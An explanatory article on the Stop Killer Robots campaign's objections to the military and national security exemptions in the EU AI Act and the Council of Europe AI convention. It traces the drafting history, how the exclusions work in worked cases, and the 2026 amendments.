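# Stop Killer Robots and the military exemptions in the EU AI Act and other civilian AI laws

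## The campaign's objection to the draft AI Act, 2021 to 2023

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets using sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Seven organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, and it launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013), its first coordinator, described the aim as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons through a treaty and national laws. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, and its *About Us* page gives the aim as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" such weapons. Its standard is meaningful human control, which requires that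 people understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The coalition applies this standard to policing and border control as well as war, which helps to explain why a disarmament campaign was interested in a European law on commercial software.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It prohibits a few uses, among them social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment) and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including AI in medical devices and much police software. Companies may sell high-risk systems in the EU only once they have met requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation and risk management. The main duty for chatbots and programs that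 generate fake video is to tell people that AI is involved, and the Act imposes few or no requirements on most other AI. Governments wrote in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021) that the rules should follow "the intensity and scope of the risks".

The exemption for military and national security uses applies however dangerous a system is, and it lifts the Act's prohibitions as well as its paperwork requirements.

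### How the exemption grew in the drafts

The European Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, could then amend the text and had to agree on it before it became law. Article 2(3) of the proposal exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, narrowed the exemption to uses within the exclusive remit of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. Neither provision mentioned national security.

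Most governments that commented found this too narrow. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, asked for written comments by 26 October. On 18 November, officials compiled those of 17 member states in a table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which was later released to the public with parts blacked out. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden all wanted national security excluded. Most cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

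As the Czech government read the Commission's draft, an intelligence agency that wrote its own AI would be exempt, but one that bought the same system from a company would not, because the system would then be on the market. It called this "not acceptable" and asked for an exemption covering systems used "predominantly" for national security or defence. Sweden objected to the word "exclusively" because, it argued, very few systems serve only security or defence, and most are dual-use, with civilian or police uses too. Estonia wanted a recital explaining that the law did not address lethal autonomous weapons because international law already governed them. It also wanted the law to apply once anyone put a military system to civilian use.

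Malta, by contrast, wanted the regulation to cover military systems, with exemptions allowed only after a public consultation and impact assessments, including on human rights. Stop Killer Robots asked for something similar two years later.

Slovenia's compromise text, which the Council of the EU circulated on 29 November 2021, reflected the majority position. The exemption now covered systems developed or used exclusively for "military or national security purposes". Slovenia also deleted the reference to the Common Foreign and Security Policy, so the military half of the exemption no longer depended on EU foreign policy. It replaced the reference with the justification that public international law was the better framework for lethal force and other military activities, which remained in the final law. The text also included Estonia's point that the regulation would apply to a military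 system used for non-military purposes.

"Public security", the wider field that includes ordinary police work, entered the drafts by a different route. In the October comments, Slovakia had asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion on whether the EU had the power to regulate national and public security in this way, and had asked for a definition of public security if the law was to cover it. France had proposed a clause preserving Article 4(2) and language permitting the use of AI to protect the public. France took over the chair in January 2022, and its texts would have allowed police to start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation in urgent cases of public security, provided they sought it afterwards. *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this provision as another national security loophole.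 However, the exception covered only the authorisation procedure, and the system would still have been subject to the Act.

By 16 May 2022, delegations had "broadly welcomed" the exclusion of national security, France reported in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022), though some still wanted a clearer definition of the term. The Council settled its negotiating position on 18 November 2022, with exemptions for military, defence and national security AI that a number of member states had sought, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) dates the approval of that position to December 2022 and Parliament's adoption of its own amendments to June 2023. Under the Council's version, according to an analysis on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's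 website, even the ban on live biometric identification would not apply where a state invoked national security.

### What counts as a military purpose

The first detailed legal objection came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a group in The Hague that later became the campaign's partner. ECNL announced its proposals on 23 March 2022 in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022). Seven other organisations endorsed them, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, but Stop Killer Robots did not sign.

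ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* deals largely with the lack of a definition of "military purposes". The EU treaties mention military operations, assets, capabilities and expenditure, but their provisions on foreign and security policy do not use that phrase. ECNL considered a remote biometric identification system, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, that also claims to read emotions. It asked whether soldiers using the system on a peacekeeping mission, which may never involve lethal force, would be using it for a military purpose. It then asked the same about civilian staff using the system on the same kind of operation. The Slovenian text gave no clear answer to either question, although the people being identified would face the same intrusion in both cases. ECNL also found it unclear whether the exemption covered a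 company that developed a system on its own initiative, without a government contract, in the hope of selling it to armies.

The paper relied on the EU's Court of Justice for its argument about national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment about data that telecoms companies had to keep for the authorities, the court held that the aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" by itself. The court said national security covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. ECNL doubted that software developers could apply this distinction. A team building an investigative tool will not know whether the user will investigate a drug ring or a bomb threat, and only the second is plausibly a matter of national security.

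ECNL's amendment kept an exemption for "operations having military or defence implications" carried out by military capabilities within the exclusive remit of the Common Foreign and Security Policy. It would have allowed national security exemptions only without prejudice to EU law, with each one assessed for strict necessity and proportionality. The paper does not address the fact that member states also run their armed forces outside EU foreign policy. Read literally, the amendment would have made those national activities subject to the Act, which few governments would have accepted.

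### Weapons outside the Act

Stop Killer Robots joined the argument in June 2022, when Catherine Connolly, who managed the campaign's research on automated decisions, published *Law-Makers Must Wake Up to the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* in the British newspaper *Byline Times*. Her main objection was that the EU's draft law ranked AI by risk but excluded the AI in autonomous weapons, which she considered high-risk "under any common understanding of the term".

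The complaint is persuasive as a description of the law's priorities, but it is less clear what including these weapons would have achieved. The Act permits "high-risk" systems on conditions, so a manufacturer that met the requirements on data, documentation and oversight could have sold its product. Certifying weapons would have done little for a campaign that wants some of them banned, and Connolly did not suggest that the Act could replace a treaty.

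Connolly's second argument was that it was naive to suppose that police forces would never consider weapons with autonomous functions under a public security exemption, or that border forces would never do so under a national security one. To show that civilian security and weapons development already overlap, she cited research by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The EU had spent more than €341 million since 2007 on border and immigration technology involving AI, including autonomous border robots, and at least one of the companies it paid was also developing increasingly autonomous weapons. The European Parliament had called for a ban on killer robots in 2018 and 2021, but only in the context of armed conflict. Connolly accepted that international human rights law binds the police whenever they use force, but she worried that no AI-specific rule would.

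This was a forecast, and the article gives no case of a European police force using such a weapon. It also relies on a doubtful account of the drafts. Connolly wrote that France and Slovakia had recently proposed amendments to exempt national and public security, and credited EDRi and ECNL with pointing out the trend. Those groups had written about the texts of Slovenia and France, so "Slovakia" may well be a mistake for Slovenia. The French provision on public security, as EDRi described it, postponed an authorisation and did not exempt police systems from the Act. The border scenario is more plausible, since a government can more easily present border control as national security, and the national security exemption survived.

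### The joint post of August 2023

By the summer of 2023 the campaign had two drafts to object to, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on AI and human rights. The Council, a separate organisation of 46 states that includes every EU member, was still negotiating the treaty and was also considering an exemption for defence and national security. ECNL's Francesca Fanucci and Connolly published a joint response on 22 August, the date given in ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023). It is the fullest statement of the campaign's position on civilian AI law.

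*What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, by Fanucci and Connolly, argues that the exemptions in the two texts would together leave military AI systems without any common European rule specific to AI. If only one text had an exemption, the other could still serve as a backstop. For example, if the EU set no rules for military AI, its members might still owe human rights duties under the convention. The paper does not claim that the systems would be lawless, and it concedes that each state would keep the power to regulate within its own jurisdiction.

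They then had to show why national rules would not be enough. They argued that defence policies are interconnected, that their effects cross borders, and that governments must take account of what the United States, China and Russia do. The last argument can support the other side equally well, because a defence ministry worried about Russian or Chinese AI has a motive to avoid binding itself, and a European minimum standard would bind neither country. The argument about interconnection is stronger, because armies that operate together share data and equipment, and a careful state gains less from its own rules when its allies have none.

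The third step moves away from weapons. Fanucci and Connolly listed other AI that armed forces were using or could use:

- sensors on air and ground vehicles that detect threats and predict how enemy ships will behave
- real-time battlefield maps that identify targets and leave out civilian areas
- facial recognition to detect infiltrators, with Ukraine's use of the company Clearview AI as the example
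- software that sorts job applications to defence agencies
- training programs that measure the progress of military personnel
- systems that help personnel travel in autonomous vehicles

Some of these uses are further from the battlefield than others. A map that identifies targets for attack is part of the use of force even if a person makes the final decision. But the recruitment example is telling, because biased software does the same harm in military and civilian hiring. The example drew on Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which ended up favouring men. An applicant whom similar software rejected for a defence job might also have less protection than one whom Amazon rejected.

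The campaign also argued that most of these tools could be repurposed for civilian use. The drafts had partly met this objection, because since November 2021 the Council's text had applied the Act to military systems used for other purposes. The risk of reuse is therefore a stronger argument for enforcing that rule better than for ending the exemption. The rule did not address harmful systems that remained in military or security use.

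The joint post used Pegasus, the phone-hacking spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, as an example of how a security label can fail, as ECNL had in 2022. Pegasus was nominally for national security and defence, but governments that bought it also used it for ordinary law enforcement and against journalists, lawyers, political dissidents and human rights defenders. Neither ECNL's paper nor the joint post argues that Pegasus is itself an AI system under the Act, so it serves as an analogy. It is a good one because the dispute is over who decides whether a use counts as national security. Under the exemption, the government using the tool makes that claim first, and anyone who doubts it has to find out about the use before they can challenge it. The joint post repeated ECNL's warning that practices the Act prohibited as an unacceptable risk could be "resuscitated" or "recycled" under the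 heading of national security.

The post ends with two demands to the EU and the Council of Europe: that "there are no blanket exemptions" for AI in the military, national defence and national security, and that such systems "undertake risk and impact assessments before they are deployed and throughout their use". The first would still allow specific, justified exemptions, and the second would apply to a weapon without prohibiting it. Stop Killer Robots repeated its separate call for new international law on the weapons themselves.

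### Competence and policy

The governments' case changed little in response. The core of the final version, *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, is the Slovenian wording of 2021. The legislators justified excluding military and defence uses by citing Article 4(2) and the special character of national and EU defence policy, which is subject to public international law. They considered that law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, they again cited Article 4(2), along with the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already apply to it. They kept the principle that an excluded system comes under the Act if it is used for other purposes, and they named law enforcement and public security among those purposes, which answers part of Connolly's concern about the police.

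ECNL argued that Article 4(2) of the treaty did not require the EU to leave these systems out, because the Act set minimum standards for products on a market and left security policy to the states. It cited *La Quadrature du Net* to show that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Sweden had cited the same judgment in October 2021 to argue that the legislators should write an explicit exclusion, since Article 4(2) alone might not keep national security out of an EU law. France expressed a similar concern about how the court would rule.

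The Swedish argument weakens the claim that the treaty left no choice, because governments would not have needed the clause if Article 4(2) had been enough on its own. The competence argument is strong for software that an intelligence service writes and runs itself, and for military operations under EU foreign policy, which ECNL was also willing to exempt. It is much weaker for a private company selling AI to a security agency, because regulating what companies sell is an ordinary part of internal market law. The Czech government and others asked for those sales to be excluded from the Act, and the Council could have refused.

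Whether international law is the better framework is a question of policy. Stop Killer Robots also wants international law to govern autonomous weapons, but it objected in 2023 that no such law yet existed. States had been discussing the subject for nearly ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. Fanucci and Connolly blamed a small minority of heavily militarised states for blocking progress, and said the talks had focused on the law of armed conflict and neglected human rights.

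The governments' reasoning is weak for military uses of AI that fall short of force. The law of armed conflict offers little to someone rejected by hiring software or whose face is scanned by a peacekeeper's camera. Human rights law does apply to them, but it does not set out how an army should test a system before using it. The second demand was meant to address this, and no rule of competence prevents a government from adopting it domestically. The harder objection is the practical one that an impact assessment of a military system would be full of security-sensitive information. Denmark had insisted in 2021 that the Act must not oblige states to reveal information against their security interests. The joint post does not specify who would review the assessments or how much of them could stay secret.

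## The military exclusion the EU adopted in 2024 and how it works

The EU adopted the governments' version, and the military exclusion is now in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the full wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. The exclusion has three parts.

The opening clause excludes areas outside the scope of EU law from the Act and preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever body a state entrusts with the work. This adds little to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. On its own, it would not have answered the question the Czech government raised in 2021 about AI that an intelligence agency buys from a company.

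The middle clause takes AI systems out of the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including when an organisation builds a system for itself. The Act can apply to a system at one of these stages but not at another.

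The Act normally applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce, but the last clause makes an exception when that output serves only military, defence or national security purposes. An American firm that analyses satellite images with its own AI and sends the results to a European defence ministry therefore has no obligations under the Act for that work.

### How the test works

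The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private contractor gets the same treatment as an army. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), whose draft the European Commission approved on 4 February 2025, conclude that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who runs it.

This also means an army is not exempt in everything it does. The guidelines take their definition of national security from the Court of Justice, which has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. They do not define a military or defence purpose, and the lack of such a definition was ECNL's main complaint in 2022. It is still unclear, for example, whether software that sorts applications for a desk job at a defence ministry serves a defence purpose or an ordinary employment one.

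Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, "exclusively" applies to each sale and each use separately. If it covered every use of a product, hardly any system would qualify, as Sweden had pointed out. A company that sells a dual-use system must comply with the Act, but an army that buys the system may use it for defence without complying. An army may also use a purely civilian product for defence outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the product. The word therefore restricts sellers much more than it restricts armies and intelligence agencies. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves, so a court could still read the word more strictly.

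A system's provider, the company that develops and supplies it, has some control over whether the Act applies, because the Act defines the system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This largely answers ECNL's question about companies that develop products for armies without a contract. The Act does not cover research and development before a product reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. After that, whether the Act applies depends on the purpose for which the company offers the product.

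The middle clause also refers only to "AI systems", whereas the exemption for scientific research in the same article refers to both systems and models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, only to armies would still have to meet the Act's separate requirements for such models, unless the general clause on national security exempted it.

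### Five cases

The Commission's guidelines apply the test to several examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

None of the examples is a weapon, but under Article 2(3) the Act does not apply to an autonomous weapons system that a manufacturer sells only to armies. Neither the manufacturer nor the army has any obligations under the Act for that system. The Act also does not apply if a private contractor operates the weapon for the army.

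If an intelligence agency hires a company to run live face recognition in a city centre to gather intelligence, the European Commission says this use is outside the Act, so neither the agency nor the company has to comply. Police using the same technology would need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, in advance except in urgent cases. They would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. They could use it only for listed aims, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

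If the company also sells the product to the police, it becomes the provider of a dual-use system and must ensure that the product meets the Act's requirements. The police must follow the Act's rules on use. The intelligence agency gets a better documented product but still needs no authorisation under the Act to use it.

The fourth case is a military system lent for disaster relief, such as a drone system that an army lends to a civil protection agency to spot people from the air. Humanitarian use, even for a few days, brings the system within the Act, and the agency must check that it complies before using it. If soldiers operated the drones themselves, this duty would presumably fall on the army. The duty may require little in either case, because Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, includes software that ranks emergency calls, dispatches rescue services or sorts patients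 by urgency, but does not mention searching for survivors from the air.

The Act covers the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency. The guidelines give no reason, but it is probably because national security is the responsibility of member states, not EU bodies. Frontex must comply as the user of a system, and its supplier must comply as the provider. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the role that national authorities have elsewhere. Annex III expressly covers EU agencies that use AI to assess the risk posed by people entering a member state, or to recognise people at the border.

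A national border force working beside Frontex might escape these rules if its government claimed a national security purpose. The claim would be weak for routine checks, because the court has emphasised threats that could destabilise a country. But someone would have to learn of the system and challenge it before a court could reject the claim.

Connolly's 2022 forecast was therefore right about national security, which the EU added to the exclusion, but wrong about public security. The Act defines law enforcement to include protecting the public against threats to public security, so it still covers ordinary police work. The policing section of Annex III lists lie detectors, profiling, assessing the reliability of evidence, and predicting who will reoffend or become a victim, but not the use of force. The Act would apply to a police robot that could fire on its own, but might impose few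 requirements on it.

### What deleting the exclusion would do

Stop Killer Robots asked in 2023 for an end to blanket exemptions, which raises the question of what would happen if legislators deleted the middle and last clauses of Article 2(3).

Article 5 contains the Act's prohibitions. They cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, some predictions of crime, the scraping of faces from the internet, emotion recognition at work and in schools, some sorting of people by their bodily features, and live face recognition by police. In 2026 the legislators added sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Neither Article 5 nor Annex III mentions weapons. They appear only in Annex II, which lists arms trafficking among the crimes that can justify live face recognition. Deleting the military exclusion would therefore not by itself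 ban autonomous weapons or class them as high-risk.

A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. They include laws on machinery, radio equipment and civil drones, but none specifically on weapons. Whether an armed drone fell under any of them would depend on each law's scope. For aviation and, since July 2026, machinery, the AI Act leaves almost all requirements to the sector's own rules anyway.

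Deleting the exclusion would affect a few weapons because of how they choose targets. A weapon that identified individuals by their faces would contain a remote biometric identification system, which Annex III classes as high-risk. One that selected people by a religion or race inferred from their faces would break the Act's ban on sorting people that way. Neither rule would cover a drone that recognised tanks or homed in on radar signals.

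The change would matter more for the other items on the campaign's 2023 list. Recruitment software for defence agencies and a peacekeeper's camera designed to read emotions would both clearly be high-risk. Companies could no longer scrape faces indiscriminately to build databases for armies. The change would have less effect on the intelligence agency using live face recognition in the city centre. Its system would become high-risk but remain legal unless the agency was doing police work, because the ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement.

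Even if the exclusion were deleted, the general clause on national security and Article 4(2) of the treaty would remain. Systems that a security service builds and runs for itself would probably stay outside the Act, and the new duties would fall mainly on companies that sell to armies and agencies. Deletion would meet much of ECNL's objection about surveillance and civil rights but do very little about the weapons that Stop Killer Robots opposes.

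### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

The Court of Justice could also narrow the exclusion without new legislation. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argued that the exclusion conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, the 2020 judgment on telecoms data that both ECNL and Sweden cited during the drafting. On her reading, governments can rely on national security only for purely governmental activity, and when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the court can review the state's actions. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, because it covers private companies as well as public bodies.

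Governments had tried almost the same wording in the Council's 2021 draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. Vogiatzoglou regards the court's case law as part of EU primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act. If she is right, a future judgment could bring contractors and suppliers back within the Act.

The conflict is uncertain, and she qualifies her claim with "arguably". The court's 2020 judgment was about whether governments could escape EU rules that otherwise applied to telecoms companies. In the AI Act, the legislators chose not to make rules for companies doing national security work, and the judgment may not prevent that choice.

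Her point about definitions is stronger. EU law describes both national security and public security in terms of serious threats to the fundamental interests of society. The court distinguishes them by the nature, seriousness and specific circumstances of the threat. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that national security covers severe threats that are present or foreseeable, while public security covers a general and permanent risk. A company cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market because it does not know what threats its customers will face.

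Despite these objections, Vogiatzoglou expected the exclusion to have limited practical effect, for two reasons. First, data protection law also exempts national security, but the court's case law limits that exemption to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence agency's AI relies on data that an internet provider or the police first collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both apply. Second, security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI themselves, and a supplier that also wants to sell to the police must either comply with the Act or maintain two versions of its product. She doubted that a separate version would be profitable. She also considered the Act's requirements fairly basic, with many exceptions for law enforcement, so suppliers have less to gain by avoiding them.

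These arguments work best for surveillance software, which has a large police market. They are much weaker for weapons, because a manufacturer that sells only to armies has no reason to build a version that complies with the Act. Vogiatzoglou acknowledges that data protection law does not cover AI that processes no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU. That would leave out a weapon that recognises vehicles, and probably most targeting of people in a war abroad. A compliant product also does not help with the agency in the city centre, because the rules on authorisation concern how the police use a system, not how a company builds it.

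### Military systems that enter civilian use

Under recital 24, anyone who repurposes a military system for civilian or police use must ensure it complies with the Act. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Raluca Besliu (2026) reported interviews from March 2026 in which several specialists disagreed about whether this is enough.

Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argued that a check at the point of entry comes too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained the model, or what assumptions they built into it. He also said that military systems treat people as potential threats, and that authorities routinely use terrorism-detection tools on street activists. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained on classified or biased data, or on data taken without consent, might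 fail civilian standards.

Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that military AI is already subject to rules. Defence ministries impose procurement, certification and operational standards that he called "de facto mandatory", and even brief civilian use of a military system makes the Act apply. Slijper was not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and would need continued monitoring.

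Gambula's reply shows that military AI is subject to some rules, but it does not answer Ajanovic. A defence ministry tests whether a system works reliably for its own forces. One of the European frameworks Gambula mentioned covers whether equipment from different countries works together (technical interoperability). A civilian regulator could not learn from either kind of check whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others.

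In principle, however, the Act can still block police use of a system even if it applies only after the military has developed it. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document where its training data came from and how people selected and labelled it. If those records are secret or do not exist, nobody can show that the system complies, and the police may not lawfully use it. Enforcement is difficult because the duty to ensure compliance falls on the organisation that wants to use the system, and an outside authority may never learn that the system began in the military.

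Besliu gave no example of a military system causing harm in Europe after such a transfer. One of her examples, a product that the Spanish company Indra aims at both defence and civil infrastructure, looks like a dual-use system, which the Act would cover from its first sale. The dispute is about systems that a company sells only to armies and that someone later adapts.

### The amendments of 2026

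The check these specialists debated is not yet fully in force. High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) noted that the amendments took effect on 27 July, three days after publication.

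Most duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including police and border systems, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these later dates because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

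The amendments that the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026 replace paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and add a paragraph 13, but they leave the military exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged. The exclusion therefore also applies to the two bans that the amendments add to Article 5, which take effect on 2 December 2026.

Because of the delay, a police force that takes over a military product today must check it against the prohibitions but not yet against the high-risk requirements. High-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. It is unclear whether an earlier sale to an army would count as placing a system on the market. If it did, a police force could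 adopt the system in 2028 and have until 2030 to make it comply.

Another amendment might help with Ajanovic's problem of missing information. An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate. The amended Article 25 specifies that this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The legislators also made breaches punishable by fines. However, the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system, and an arms manufacturer could easily say so in its manuals. It is also doubtful that the duty binds a manufacturer that sold only to armies, since those sales fell outside the Act.

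## The Council of Europe convention and other civilian AI texts, 2023 to 2026

When Fanucci and Connolly objected to both European drafts in August 2023, the AI convention could still have covered the military systems that the AI Act was going to leave out. The convention came from the Council of Europe, which was founded in 1949 and works mainly on human rights. Its members include the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine as well as the EU countries. Its treaties bind only the states that ratify them, whereas the EU can pass laws that bind companies directly.

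The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. People who believe a member state has violated their rights under it can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Governments run the organisation through its Committee of Ministers. Its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gives opinions that the governments can ignore.

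### What the convention asks of states

A committee of government representatives negotiated the AI convention at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part, and the European Commission represented the EU. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention requires states to apply the human rights they already recognise to AI systems, from design to retirement, and creates no new rights.

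*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, 2024), written for the Parliamentary Assembly, describes the duties the convention places on states. They must put seven principles into practice, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and provide an effective remedy when AI leads to human rights violations. Under Article 16, they must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Each state must also designate a body to oversee compliance and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

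These duties leave each government wide discretion. It can meet many of them by keeping existing laws, and it decides which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. For private companies not working for the state, it can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, complained in March 2024 that the draft prohibited nothing outright.

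Even without its exemption for defence, the convention would not have banned autonomous weapons systems. But Article 16 would then have met much of the campaign's second demand of 2023, which was for risk and impact assessments of military AI. Deleting the AI Act's military exclusion would do less to meet that demand, because few weapons would count as high-risk under the Act.

### The open letter of March 2024

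ECNL kept pressing the point until the negotiations ended. On 5 March 2024, shortly before the last session, ECNL and the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch were collecting signatures for a letter to the negotiators. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) lists more than 90 organisations, and ECNL (2024) published a longer list of about 100, including EDRi and Statewatch. Stop Killer Robots is on neither list. One of the less expected signatories is EUROMIL, a European federation of military associations and trade unions. A defence exemption would exclude its members' working lives, among other matters.

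The letter called for the convention to cover companies and public bodies equally, and for negotiators to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". Most of the text is about the first demand. The case against the exemptions takes up two sentences, with no mention of weapons. The signatories argued that nothing justified unconditionally waiving safeguards that normally apply to security and defence under international, European and national law.

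The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, also warned on 14 March that the national security exemption would leave a gap in protection against AI surveillance. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. Campaigners wrote to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, proposing that the United States exempt itself from provisions that conflicted with American law, so that other countries could keep the safeguards they were willing to accept.

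They had little chance to influence the final wording. Civil society and industry had 68 observers at the talks, but only potential parties to the treaty could attend the drafting group. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the negotiations for the Assembly, wrote that this group settled some of the compromises on scope at the last moment and left the full committee no time for meaningful debate. Babická and Giacomin worked for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, they wrote that the European Commission had lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. If their account is right, the EU helped to remove the backstop that Fanucci and Connolly had hoped for.

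### National security and national defence in Article 3

Article 3 covers national security and national defence in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 2 does not require a state to apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention.

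If an intelligence agency uses AI to search phone and travel records for people who may be planning an attack, its government can choose whether to apply the convention to this work. If it chooses not to, it need not assess the software's effects under Article 16. The search must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, because human rights treaties require that of any such interference with privacy.

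If an army uses a decision support system, software that proposes targets for an officer to approve or reject, the convention does not apply and the government has no choice to make. The law of armed conflict and human rights treaties still govern any resulting attack, independently of the convention.

The difference between the two cases is small for a government that declines to apply the convention to its intelligence agency, because its human rights duties come from older treaties either way. But paragraph 2 does add the condition about democratic institutions. If the agency used its software against opposition politicians, another party could argue that the state had breached the AI convention itself. The other party could not argue this over a matter of national defence. Ævarsdóttir was unimpressed by these conditions, since a state that uses the exemption does not have to report on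 it to the other parties.

The two European texts compare as follows.

| | AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI convention, national security | AI convention, national defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is left out | AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes | Activities at any stage of an AI system's life that protect national security interests | All matters relating to national defence |
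| Test | The particular sale or use serves those purposes exclusively | The activity relates to those interests, and the state chooses not to apply the convention | The matter relates to national defence |
| Duties that remain | National and international law, and other EU law where it applies | International law, including human rights treaties, and respect for democratic institutions | International law, including human rights treaties and the law of armed conflict |

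The convention's tests are looser, because an activity only has to be "related to" national security or defence to be exempt. The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, narrows the national security test. Under its reading, dual-use systems remain covered as far as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. Ordinary police work is also covered, even against threats to public security, but only if national security is not at stake.

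That last condition matters for counter-terrorism. Police who use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack must follow the AI Act's rules on authorisation. But their government could decline to apply the convention to the same operation by saying that national security was at stake.

The explanatory report offers no similar guidance on defence. A drone that an army lends for disaster relief is presumably not a matter of national defence during the loan, but the report does not address this case. It also does not address whether recruitment software at a defence ministry counts as national defence.

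### The older convention as a safeguard

The strongest objection to both exemptions is that the European Convention on Human Rights has nothing like them. It allows governments to restrict some rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, to protect national security. Each restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, and the Strasbourg court can check whether it meets these conditions. The convention also applies in wartime. Article 15 lets a state derogate from some of its duties during war, which, as Babická and Giacomin point out, shows that the convention extends to national defence.

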